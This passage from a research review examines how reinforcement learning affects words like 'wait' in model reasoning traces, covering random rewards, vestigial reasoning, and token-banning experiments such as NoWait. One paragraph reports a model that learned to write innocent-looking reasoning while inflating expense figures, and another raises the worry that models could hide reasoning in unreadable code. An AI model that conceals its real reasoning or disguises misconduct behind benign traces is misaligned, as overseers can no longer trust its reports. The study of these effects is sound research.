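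Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by training the same model on random rewards with and without clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Clipping also affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any time. They calculated that the unclipped part of the signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment, because under random rewards the unclipped part averages to zero, while even a small consistent correction accumulates.

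Their explanation is that random rewards harm strong models less because strong models give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. But in their formula, the expected loss equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have provided. Their explanation may therefore account for why training is steadier for strong models, but not for why those models improve.

Other researchers question how much there is to explain. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues point out that the expected update under random rewards is exactly zero, and report that algorithms that follow the true gradient behave accordingly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise the baselines in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argue that RL should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training.

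*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME competition. It also describes a test of whether models had memorised MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Some of the 21.4-point gain may therefore come from recalling familiar problems. Memorisation alone would not explain the growth of code reasoning.

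For *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems to avoid memorised questions. They trained two versions of OLMo-2, a fully open model, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The earlier version came from the end of general training, and the later one from shortly after the start of a stage with more task-focused text. When both learned from answers written by the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from what each version already knew.

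Individual runs varied widely. In one condition, the later version started at 13.5% and gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, but its best run reached 80%. Drift would produce this pattern if some runs happened to strengthen a useful habit. The average gain may be positive partly because a model that starts at 13.5% has much more room to rise than to fall. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%.

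Clipping still matters for recurring words even if it doesn't explain the gains in accuracy. Park and colleagues proved, under simplified conditions, that clipping's upper limit makes a model's choices more predictable and its lower limit makes them more varied. Chen and colleagues found that random rewards made the model steadily more predictable with both limits in place, but less predictable without clipping. The effect may be slight when training steps are small compared with the limits. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calculates that, to a first approximation, clipping does not change the average direction of learning in that case.

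### Rare words

Rare words drift slowly on average, but they do so in jumps. When a word with a probability of 1% appears in an answer, its logit changes 99 times as much as it does, in the opposite direction, when the word is absent from an answer with the same advantage. Whether a rare word becomes more or less common can therefore depend on a few appearances.

On easy problems, most of these appearances will be in correct answers. If seven of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +0.38 and the wrong one about −2.65. The advantages still average out to zero, but a word that appears only three times, once in each of three such groups, has a 67% chance of appearing only in correct answers. Most rare words would therefore become slightly more likely, and a few would become much less likely.

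A model also has thousands of rare words it can use. If 1,000 words with no effect each appeared five times on problems that the model solves half the time, about 31 of them would appear only in correct answers. This kind of luck could explain why an odd word becomes a habit in one company's models and nowhere else. To become common, the word would still need to get lucky repeatedly or be reinforced through shared weights.

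In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, a study of rare tokens, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in correct answers that a small Qwen model wrote during its first 50 GRPO updates. At each checkpoint they examined, the marked passages contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens. All of these tokens received the same positive advantage as the sound reasoning around them. The counts show that stray text regularly receives credit, but they don't show that the credit made any of it habitual.

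A remedy called tail-aware credit calibration compares a token's log-probability with the average log-probability under the model's predictions at that point. A token well below that average is reinforced less, but the reduction is limited so that useful rare tokens can still become more common. For two equally unlikely words, the reduction is therefore larger where the model's probability was concentrated on a few continuations than where it was spread over many. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 28.6% to 31.8% for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 40.6% to 43.8% for one with 4 billion.

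These gains suggest that accidental credit does some harm. But the method weakens every surprising token in a successful answer, whether or not it is an error, so part of the improvement could come from steadier training. The method would also do little about an established habit, because "wait" is no longer surprising once it is common.

### Reasoning that has outlived its use

A word can also stop being useful after training has made it common, which is the main idea behind Biddulph's essay on vestigial reasoning. Biddulph came to think that RL strengthens whatever accompanies reward, having earlier assumed that it would make every token in a trace useful.

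In the loan task, a model might at first write that an applicant is Canadian, and that sentence would make it more likely to approve the loan. Since the hidden rule favours Canadians, training strengthens the sentence. Meanwhile, the model is learning to decide directly from the application. Once it can do that reliably, the sentence no longer affects the reward. Training then neither strengthens nor removes it, so it stays at roughly the frequency it had reached.

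This agrees with the zero result. Training reinforced the sentence while it was useful, and it doesn't consistently strengthen or weaken a sentence that has no effect. Biddulph also counts superstitious text as vestigial. If a trace doesn't mention nationality and the model approves a Canadian by luck, the update strengthens that trace too. But unless the trace made approval more likely, this is only drift that other lucky approvals will cancel out.

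Arditi found that the trained model still followed the rule most of the time without its reasoning trace, which fits the claim that most of the reasoning had become unnecessary. But Arditi tested only the fully trained model, so the result can't show whether the reasoning was ever needed.

A reader of Biddulph's essay described a similar result with a model that filed expense claims. Training rewarded it for getting more money and penalised it for openly planning to lie. It learned to write innocent-looking reasoning traces while inflating the figures, and it still inflated the figures when the reader deleted the traces.

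Other versions of the loan task show that a word's usefulness depends on how the model already tends to use it. If the hidden rule is to approve applicants with a positive net income, mentioning income tends to lead to the right decision. If the rule is to approve only those with a negative net income, the same mention misleads the model, because it treats a high income as a reason to approve. Biddulph argues that training then favours traces that discuss something else. Those traces may look irrelevant, but they help the model avoid a misleading thought, at least until it has learned the rule.

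Another reader objected that idle text survives mainly because developers don't penalize it. If each token slightly reduced the reward, training would steadily discourage words that do nothing. Biddulph agreed that such a length penalty would probably remove vestigial reasoning but advised against it, because it might also lead the model to compress its reasoning into a code that people can't read. Some argue the opposite, that long traces leave more room for hidden messages.

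A length penalty would work much better on habits that add many tokens than on single words. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a 1,000-token answer loses a tenth of a point. In groups of eight like those in the worked example, a round of pointless rechecking that adds 500 tokens would get an average push of −0.025, which overtakes the noise after about 50 groups. A single "hmm" would get an average push of −0.00005 and need about 12.5 million groups. Shared weights would speed this up for a word that the model uses many times in each answer. Even so, a model trained with a mild length penalty could stop rechecking needlessly long before it stopped using words like "hmm".

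## Does reinforcement learning create “wait” or inherit it?

RL can only strengthen text that a model sometimes writes, so "wait" must have had some probability before RL began. If base models almost never write the word and RL makes it common, something about the RL training must favour it. But if base models already write it often, its frequency after RL may reflect the text they were trained on more than its usefulness. In most of the open models that researchers have traced, the base model already wrote "wait" often, although RL can still make the word more common or remove it.

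### Reflection before any reward

DeepSeek-AI presented reflection as a behavior R1-Zero developed during RL. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Zichen Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, and several Qwen and Llama base models on 500 competition problems. Nearly all of them reflected in some of their answers before any RL. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again," then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows.

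Liu and colleagues left "wait" out of their count of reflective answers because the word too often appeared in text that didn't reflect on anything. They instead searched for 15 narrower expressions, such as "recheck" and "think again", and also had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. So V3-Base could write "wait" as a reflection marker, but how often it does is unknown. The expressions varied by model family. Llama models often wrote "think again", and Qwen models often wrote "verify again", which didn't appear in the DeepSeek models' answers. Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in pretraining data explain this.

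R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but reflection didn't reliably help. Liu and colleagues took problems on which it sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers that contained reflection with those that didn't. On nearly half of the problems, the reflective answers were no more accurate than the others. Because each comparison uses answers to the same problem, it isn't distorted by harder problems prompting more reflection. But a model may reflect mostly when an attempt has already gone wrong, in which case reflection could help without making the reflective answers more accurate than the rest.

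*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) looked for reflection in base models that were still in training, using 40 versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points. The researchers planted small errors in correct solutions, added "Wait," at the end and let the model continue. After 198 billion tokens of pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model could already recover from some of the errors. One of its continuations reads, "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8." The model recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of 240 pairings of a model version with a test set, and from at least one of its own errors in 154 of 240. One recovery is an easy standard to meet when most of the sets of planted errors contain thousands of problems, but accuracy also rose with the amount of pretraining.

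The researchers supplied the "Wait," here, so the experiment shows what the models did after the word and not whether they would have written it. On grade-school problems, Essential AI compared it with adding nothing and with adding "Wait, I made a mistake". The results fitted a simple mixture:

accuracy with "Wait," = e × M + (1 − e) × N

Here e is the share of responses that acknowledged an error after "Wait,". M is the accuracy when "Wait, I made a mistake" was added, and N is the share of problems that the model solved without mentioning an error when nothing was added. "Wait," therefore helped when the model went on to acknowledge an error, and otherwise made no difference.

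These models had learned, without any RL, what tends to follow "wait", but they seldom write the word unprompted. Kou and colleagues counted 0.16 uses per 1,000 tokens in the output of the finished OLMo-2 7B base model, and none in the output of the versions that its developers then fine-tuned and trained with RL.

A base model's existing habits can affect how much it gains from RL. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical RL training on Countdown, a game of combining numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Both models started at a similar low level, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Before RL, Qwen was already more likely than Llama to check results, abandon failing attempts, set subgoals and work backwards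 from the target.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that displayed them, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the same RL, the fine-tuned Llama matched or outperformed Qwen. It did equally well when the example solutions showed the habits but were all wrong. When the examples were the same length but contained only placeholder tokens, Llama stayed at about 30–35%, so learning to write more was not enough. Additional pretraining on mathematical text also brought Llama up to Qwen's level when the text was rich in the four habits, but helped little otherwise.

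This is good causal evidence that checking and backtracking help a model learn, at least in a game that rewards trial and error. But it concerns behaviour, which may not match the words a model uses. Early in RL, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, still checking for errors but no longer commenting on the failures.

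### Accuracy can rise without the word

Kou and colleagues tracked how often open models wrote "wait" over the course of training. They counted the word as near absent if a model wrote it less than once per 20,000 tokens. Eighteen zero-RL runs, from nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, began below this threshold, and 17 were still below it at the end. Across all 18, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points.

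They settled part of the counting rule after seeing some results. Several released models had scored far lower in these tests than their developers reported, so they excluded runs they could not roughly reproduce. Including those runs changes the proportion only slightly, from 17 of 18 to 22 of 23.

In Open-Reasoner-Zero, a run that started from Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%. The trained model wrote "wait" four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. Other reflection markers did not replace it either. In three runs by Kou and colleagues, nearly all the sentence openings that might signal a revision were "however", and practically none were "hmm", "hold on" or "let me check".

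The gains from RL are probably smaller than they look, because an unsuitable prompt can make a base model fail problems it could otherwise solve. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of MATH-500 when given only the question, but 0.0% with R1-Zero's prompt format. In Kou and colleagues' evaluation, RL raised the same model's score from 16.9% to 76.0%, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to handle the prompt.

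Final accuracy avoids this problem. Three of the models that Kou and colleagues tested share the base Qwen2.5-32B:

| Model | Training after the base | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | Under 0.01 | 91.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning, then RL | 4.42 | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 3.25 | 89.5% |

The limit on response length may have lowered the scores of models that write longer traces, and MATH-500 is too easy to separate strong models well. Still, a model can evidently solve nine in ten of these problems and almost never write "wait".

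The one exception among the 18 runs was General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model produced "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model produced it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens. This is more than a hundredfold increase, although a single occurrence is an unreliable baseline. Most of the trained model's uses began a self-correction, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with the same recipe produced "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. When Kou and colleagues applied their own recipe to the 4-billion-parameter base, the rate briefly reached 0.08 and then fell back to 0.03.

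Kou and colleagues suspect that this base model already had a latent tendency to write "wait", because one stage of Qwen3's pretraining used more reasoning and synthetic text. RL can therefore make "wait" go from very rare to occasional, at least with some base models. Even then, the rate was less than a tenth of the typical rate after fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

Reflective vocabulary can also grow without "wait". In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time. With one such problem, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and they reported that self-reflective terms became more frequent during this training. Kou and colleagues found no "wait" in a released model trained on a different single problem, so other words probably account for the increase.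 A combined count of reflective words, such as one over DeepSeek-AI's list of ten, can hide which words became more frequent.

None of the 18 runs used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the evidence comes from English mathematics. Much larger models might behave differently. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied zero-RL to a trillion-parameter model and reported that self-verification and a humanlike tone emerged spontaneously. But as Kou and colleagues point out, there is no figure for how often the base model already wrote "wait". Tang and colleagues also interrupted RL to fine-tune the base model on shortened traces from the first stage, so the later stages started with phrasing the model had copied from those traces.

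The late surge of "wait" in R1-Zero's training would fit RL amplifying a rare word inherited from the base model, but we can't tell by how much without knowing how often the base model used it.

### Where the word comes from

The most common source of "wait" is fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Kou and colleagues examined 14 models fine-tuned this way whose base models lacked the word. Thirteen wrote "wait" at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The other, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, tends to open sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

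Models can also start using "wait" before RL. OLMo-3's developers released versions from throughout its training, so Kou and colleagues could trace when the change happened. During general pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" no more than 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate was 4.03 after mid-training, a stage with more specialised text that included reasoning traces, and 4.9 in the finished base model, which had not yet undergone any RL. Accuracy on MATH-500 also rose during mid-training, from 0.1% to 35.7%.

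This identifies the stage at which "wait" appeared but not the documents it came from. A panel of experts examined 27 uses of the word from the mid-training stage and judged only 15 to be reflective.

Many recent base models also use "wait" before any RL. MiMo-7B-Base writes it 4.95 times per 1,000 tokens, and all four Qwen3.5 bases that Kou and colleagues tested use it. Applying RL directly to such a model doesn't test whether RL can create the habit, even though the run skips the usual fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

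### What RL does to an inherited "wait"

In OLMo-3's published zero-RL run, the rate of "wait" rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900, then fell to 12.4 in the final model (12.68 when averaged over six rounds of sampling). MiMo's zero-RL run raised it less, from 4.95 to 6.62. RL changed the rate little in OLMo-3 models that had already been fine-tuned. It rose from 3.9 to 4.5 in the 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 4.5 to 4.2 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

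The increase in the zero-RL run was much larger on easy problems. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, the rate rose from 4.62 to 17.10 per 1,000 tokens. On the much harder AIME 2024, it rose from 5.03 to 7.37. The opposite pattern would be more likely if the word had spread only where checks are most useful. Reinforcing useful uses of the word could also have made useless ones more common. Hard problems may also need more text between pauses.

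The model also came to use the word differently. In the base model, 88.9% of occurrences of "wait" were followed by a comma, compared with 37.5% at the end of RL. Repetitions such as "Wait, wait" nearly doubled as a share of all uses, and the average sentence beginning with the word shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1. On one problem that Kou and colleagues followed through training, the base model used "wait" to question a result, as in "Wait, is that correct?" The final model also used it to restate values that were already right.

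Usefulness alone doesn't explain the growth, because another training recipe did not produce it. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for drifting from the starting model. "Wait" ended at 0.81 times its rate in the base, compared with 1.58 times at the same step of the published run. When they added a small penalty, the rate stayed close to where it started. The recipes differ in several ways, and Kou and colleagues have not identified which difference matters.

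Sampling temperature has an even larger effect. Lowering it makes a model favour its most likely next tokens. At a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.0, the final OLMo-3 model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, while the base model stayed at 5.1. At that setting, 29.1% of the final model's responses also reached the length limit. A single figure for how much RL amplified the word can therefore be misleading.

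### Planting "wait" in a model that lacked it

In one experiment, RL removed "Wait," from the output of a model that had been fine-tuned to write it. Kou and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which hardly ever writes the word, and fine-tuned it on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it did not write the word once in more than three million tokens. Over the same steps, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

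"Wait" might have disappeared during RL only because it was more common in long responses. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses reached the limit of 3,072 tokens and so earned no reward, and RL cut the average response from 2,466 tokens to 767.

Kou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens, measuring the rate of "wait" only in responses that finished within the limit. They decided in advance that if the rate stayed above half its starting value, they would attribute the disappearance to length, and if it fell below a fifth, they would conclude that RL penalised the word itself. The rate fell from 7.45 per 1,000 tokens to less than 0.01, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. In a parallel run, they planted "Next," instead. Accuracy rose similarly, from 40.2% to 66.6%, and the trained model never wrote "wait".

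The control makes it unlikely that the length limit was the whole cause, but it doesn't show that RL penalised "wait" in particular. Even with the higher limit, 23.3% of the fine-tuned model's responses were cut off, and about a fifth got stuck in loops. RL may have removed the whole planted style, including "wait", and returned the model to the way the base originally wrote. The version of the original experiment that planted "Next," supports this reading, because RL removed about 88% of the uses of "Next," even though the word has no obvious connection with doubt or rechecking.

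The planted word may also have served little purpose in the solutions, since Kou and colleagues made the comparison solutions by replacing or deleting only that word. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a "wait" that leads to real checks. It does show that a frequent word can disappear quickly under RL, so a useless habit doesn't necessarily persist just because the model started with it.

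### Does the amplified word track errors?

Kou and colleagues predicted before their main experiments that RL would make "wait" less closely tied to mistakes, as would happen if RL turned the word into a mere tic. The results for OLMo-3's zero-RL run contradicted this prediction.

For each problem, they prepared the beginning of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error. The model continued both, and they recorded whether it wrote a revision marker, such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually", within two sentences. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty beginnings after which a marker appeared. The false-alarm rate, F, is the same share for the correct beginnings. Two formulas from signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study perception, combine them:

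d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is zero if the model writes markers equally often after correct and faulty steps, and it grows as the difference between the two rates increases. The criterion, c, is the threshold for writing a marker, so a lower value means the model writes markers more readily.

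| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any revision marker, before RL | About 57% | 34.7% | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Any revision marker, after RL | About 78% | 37.8% | 1.09 | −0.24 |
| "Wait" alone, before RL | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| "Wait" alone, after RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

(The two approximate hit rates follow from the other figures in their rows.)

After RL, the model wrote "wait" more often in general, but the increase was much larger after errors. Even so, if one step in 20 of an ordinary trace contained an error and these rates carried over, only about 11% of the base model's uses of "wait" and 13% of the trained model's would follow an error.

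The model's accuracy on MATH-500 also rose from 52.3% to 84.9% during this run. A model that detects more errors will flag more of them, in whatever words it tends to use. The test is therefore good evidence that "wait" is at least a sign that the model has detected an error. It doesn't show that writing the word helps to correct the error, and it covers only simple arithmetic slips.

Actual revisions seem to have become more common along with “wait”. Experts labelled a sample of 60 sentences without knowing their source. Based on their labels, the estimated share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% in the base model to 15.9% late in RL, though the late-RL estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 4.4% to 36.0%). On the same sentences, labels from one of two AI judges showed a fall, from 26.0% to 12.9%.

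That disagreement matters because much of the research on reflection relies on AI judges. Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to identify the four habits, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used GPT-4o to track similar behaviours during zero-RL training. The judge that made the errors was a much smaller model, so they don't discredit these results. But counting words isn't a reliable substitute for a judge, since *SimpleRL-Zoo* found that keyword counts could diverge from the behaviours GPT-4o identified.

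RL can raise accuracy without "wait", so the word isn't necessary for the gains. But OLMo-3's "wait" may not be idle, because its extra uses cluster after errors, and they would not be expected to cluster there if chance rewards alone had made the word more common. Most likely, RL both strengthened a real response to mistakes and spread the word to many places where it does nothing.

Kou and colleagues, citing Skinner's pigeons, tried to test whether "wait" is a ritual by inserting words after correct steps. According to their main AI judge, the final OLMo-3 model revised the step 20.8% of the time after "Wait," and 5.5% after "Next,". For the base model, the figures were 11.7% and 5.0%. The final model revised about as often after "Hold on," (21.3%) as after "Wait,", so any effect probably comes from the meaning rather than the particular word.

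However, the judge was unreliable here and caught only 26.8% of the revisions that experts identified in a sample. A second measure, which looked for changed numbers, found no difference between "Wait," and "Next,". It was also unreliable, since only 5 of 50 flagged changes were real. Kou and colleagues therefore treat the insertion test as inconclusive.

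## What happens to accuracy when “wait” is removed?

When researchers stop a model from writing "wait" and similar words, its reasoning gets shorter. Accuracy on competition mathematics drops for smaller distilled models. It barely changes for several large RL-trained models, though at least one of them loses about six points on science questions. Removing the words does the least harm when it is limited to points where the model is already fairly sure of its answer.

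### How a ban works

A model turns its scores for the possible next tokens, the logits z, into probabilities:

probability of token v = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

Researchers ban a word by replacing its logit with a large negative number. This lowers the word's probability to practically zero and raises the probabilities of the other tokens in proportion to what they were. If a model would have written "Wait" 60% of the time, "So" 30% and "But" 10%, then with "Wait" banned it writes "So" 75% of the time and "But" 25%.

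The ban takes effect after the model has computed its logits. It doesn't change the weights or whatever internal state made "Wait" likely, and that state can still influence later tokens. A model that has detected a mistake may therefore still correct it using different words.

### NoWait

The best-known ban is NoWait, which Chenlong Wang and colleagues describe in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. To build their word list, they ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025, split the traces at blank lines and took the most frequent keywords. They describe a list of 15 words but print 17. The ban covers any token that contains a listed word, except for unsuitable matches they removed by hand, such as "Ohio" (which contains "oh") and evidently "know", since it appears in one of their published traces.

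They tested five series of models on four benchmarks of text questions, four of questions about images and two about videos. Their headline result is the largest reduction in trace length for each series, which ranged from 27% to 51%. Some reductions were much smaller, such as 13% to 16% for Qwen3-32B on mathematics.

The two models that answer questions about images and videos lost accuracy in nine of ten comparisons, usually by two to four points. The largest loss was on EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning over text and images together, where Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking fell from 34.8% to 27.5% as its traces shrank by 60%. But banning the words lowered accuracy far less than skipping the reasoning did. When Wang and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B to go straight to its answer, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 73.3% to 46.7%, compared with 71.3% under the ban.

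### RL-trained and distilled models

On mathematics, Chenlong Wang and colleagues found a clear difference between models they class as RL-trained and models they class as distilled. Each figure is an average over five runs, without and then with the ban:

| Model | Class | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | RL-trained | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% |
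| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | RL-trained | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | RL-trained | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Distilled | 96.3% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 73.3% | 78.0% → 61.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distilled | 97.5% → 94.5% | 77.3% → 72.7% | 74.6% → 60.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distilled | 93.8% → 95.5% | 70.0% → 65.3% | 70.0% → 56.7% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Distilled | 71.5% → 72.0% | 39.3% → 30.7% | 44.7% → 33.3% |
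| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled | 73.0% → 72.0% | 34.7% → 26.7% | 40.0% → 31.3% |

AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, and most of these models already solved more than 90% of them, so its scores are of little use for comparing the RL-trained and distilled models. On the two AIME exams, which are harder, the RL-trained models gained accuracy in three comparisons and lost it in three. The distilled models lost accuracy in all ten of theirs, by about 5 to 17 points. Each AIME exam has only 30 problems, so a gap of up to about ten points between two scores could be chance, but ten losses out of ten are hard to explain by chance.

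The largest losses are probably exaggerated. Before the ban, the three smaller Qwen3 models all outscored the larger Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, which is odd. With the ban, scores rise with model size, as expected. On AIME 2024, where the scores before the ban look normal, the smaller Qwen3 models lost about five points each, which is likely the better estimate of the effect.

Wang and colleagues argue that RL teaches models to reflect too readily, so the ban mostly removes unnecessary checks. They say a distilled model has copied the structure of another model's traces and can't reason well when the ban breaks that structure. It may have seen most checks begin with "wait" and had little practice starting them any other way, whereas an RL-trained model has practised on its own attempts. If so, "wait" is functional for the distilled model but replaceable for the RL-trained one.

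Size could also explain the gap. The distilled models have 4 to 14 billion parameters, while two of the three RL-trained models have 32 billion. The two groups' training also overlaps. QwQ-32B was fine-tuned before RL, and Kou and colleagues list Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as having gone through both. A better test would ban the words in the same model before and after RL.

The difference between the RL-trained and distilled models disappears on science questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the RL-trained Qwen3-32B fell from 69.2% to 63.1%, slightly more than the distilled Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B did. Each score comes from nearly 1,000 attempts, so that drop is unlikely to be chance. (The results table also shows Qwen3-4B rising from 53.5% to 76.3%, above every other model, which looks like a misprint.) So even for an RL-trained model,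 the claim that the words are unnecessary holds mainly for competition mathematics.

### Do the words carry information about the answer?

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*. They found that a model's internal state is unusually informative about the correct answer at certain tokens, including "wait" and "hmm". Banning those tokens lowered accuracy significantly, while banning the same number of other, randomly chosen tokens made little difference.

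Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is very hard to calculate for internal states, which consist of thousands of numbers, so Qian and colleagues used a substitute called the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion:

HSIC = trace(K_X H K_Y H) / (n − 1)²

K_X contains the similarities between the internal states of n examples, K_Y contains the similarities between the model's representations of the correct answers, and H subtracts the averages. The score is high if examples with similar internal states also have similar answers. But Qian and colleagues plot the score for individual problems, and it isn't clear what the n examples are in that case.

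They applied the measure to 100 mathematics problems, using five distilled versions of R1 and QwQ-32B. A token counted as a peak if its score exceeded the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles, a standard test for outliers. Between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens qualified. To express the peaks as words, they identified the token that the internal state at each peak made most likely.

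"Wait" was not the most typical word at the peaks. Frequent peak words included "So", "Let", "Hmm", "The" and "Okay" in four of the distilled models, and "To", "the", "we" and "Let" in QwQ-32B. The measurements also covered only about the first 512 tokens of each trace, where a model is usually still restating the problem and choosing an approach, so the peaks are little evidence about a "wait" that comes thousands of tokens later.

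A peak doesn't show that the word contributes anything, either. The model picks each word from the internal state, so the information was there before the word. That fits a symptom as well as it fits a functional habit. Qian and colleagues do prove that a model's error rate, p_e, has an upper limit that falls as its internal states carry more information about the answer, y:

p_e ≤ ½ [ H(y) − Σⱼ I(y; hⱼ | h₁, …, hⱼ₋₁) ]

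Here H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the answer, and each term in the sum is the information that state hⱼ adds to the states before it. Each peak is calculated from one state on its own, so all of the information in it could already be in earlier states.

In another experiment, Qian and colleagues ran the internal state through the same layer twice whenever the model wrote one of the peak words. This raised a distilled Llama model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by a relative 20%, or at most five of the 30 problems. The experiment tested the effect of the state rather than the word.

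### Do the two results conflict?

The two studies mostly agree about distilled models. Qian and colleagues worked almost entirely with distilled models, the kind that lost accuracy under NoWait.

The word lists also differ. For a related experiment, Qian and colleagues narrowed their peak tokens to 15 meaningful words, only five of which ("wait", "hmm", "but", "now" and "maybe") are on the NoWait list. The other ten include "so", "let", "if", "since", "therefore" and "to". Mathematics is hard to write without these words, so banning them could lower accuracy even if reflection were useless.

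Banning random tokens may also have been too weak a control. A model's vocabulary contains more than 100,000 tokens, most of which never appear in a given solution. If the random tokens came from the whole vocabulary, banning them would change almost nothing.

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, banned 31 reflective words, including "wait", "hmm", "I", "we" and "let", in two distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. As a fairer control, they also tested the models with a ban on other words that the models used about equally often. Both models scored higher without the reflective words than without the control words on all four benchmarks, though some of the gaps were tiny. This is the reverse of what Qian and colleagues found, but the control was easy to beat because the control words included "that",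 "which" and "from".

Compared with no ban, the 7-billion-parameter model gained on three of the four benchmarks. On AIME 2024, it rose from 21.6% to 23.4%, but under NoWait the same model fell from 34.7% to 26.7%. Different length limits probably explain much of this difference. Yu and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, while this model's traces on AIME 2024 averaged 7,755 tokens in the NoWait tests, where the limit was 32,768. Under a tight limit, a ban that shortens traces lets more of them reach an answer, which can hide any harm to the reasoning.

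The limit should matter least on GSM8K, whose grade-school problems need only short solutions. The ban lowered accuracy there from 91.2% to 89.5% for the larger model and from 78.6% to 75.6% for the smaller one. These losses are small, but with 1,319 problems and five runs they are probably not due to chance.

The ban made the larger model's individual attempts at GSM8K problems slightly less reliable, but the model could still find correct solutions. When Yahan Yu and colleagues gave it 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 98.3% of the problems at least once with the ban and 97.3% without it.

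### What models write instead

Models under a ban often keep checking their work in other words. Chenlong Wang and colleagues published two traces of Qwen3-32B solving a pair of equations for x + y. In its ordinary trace, the model finds the right answer, 36, and then derives it again several times. Under the ban it also gets 36, then writes "Hold on" and substitutes the numbers back into both equations. It later writes "BUT hold on", because the ban evidently missed the capitalized "BUT", and solves the problem a second way under the heading "ALTERNATIVE APPROACH". The first answer was right in both traces, so the checking made no difference.

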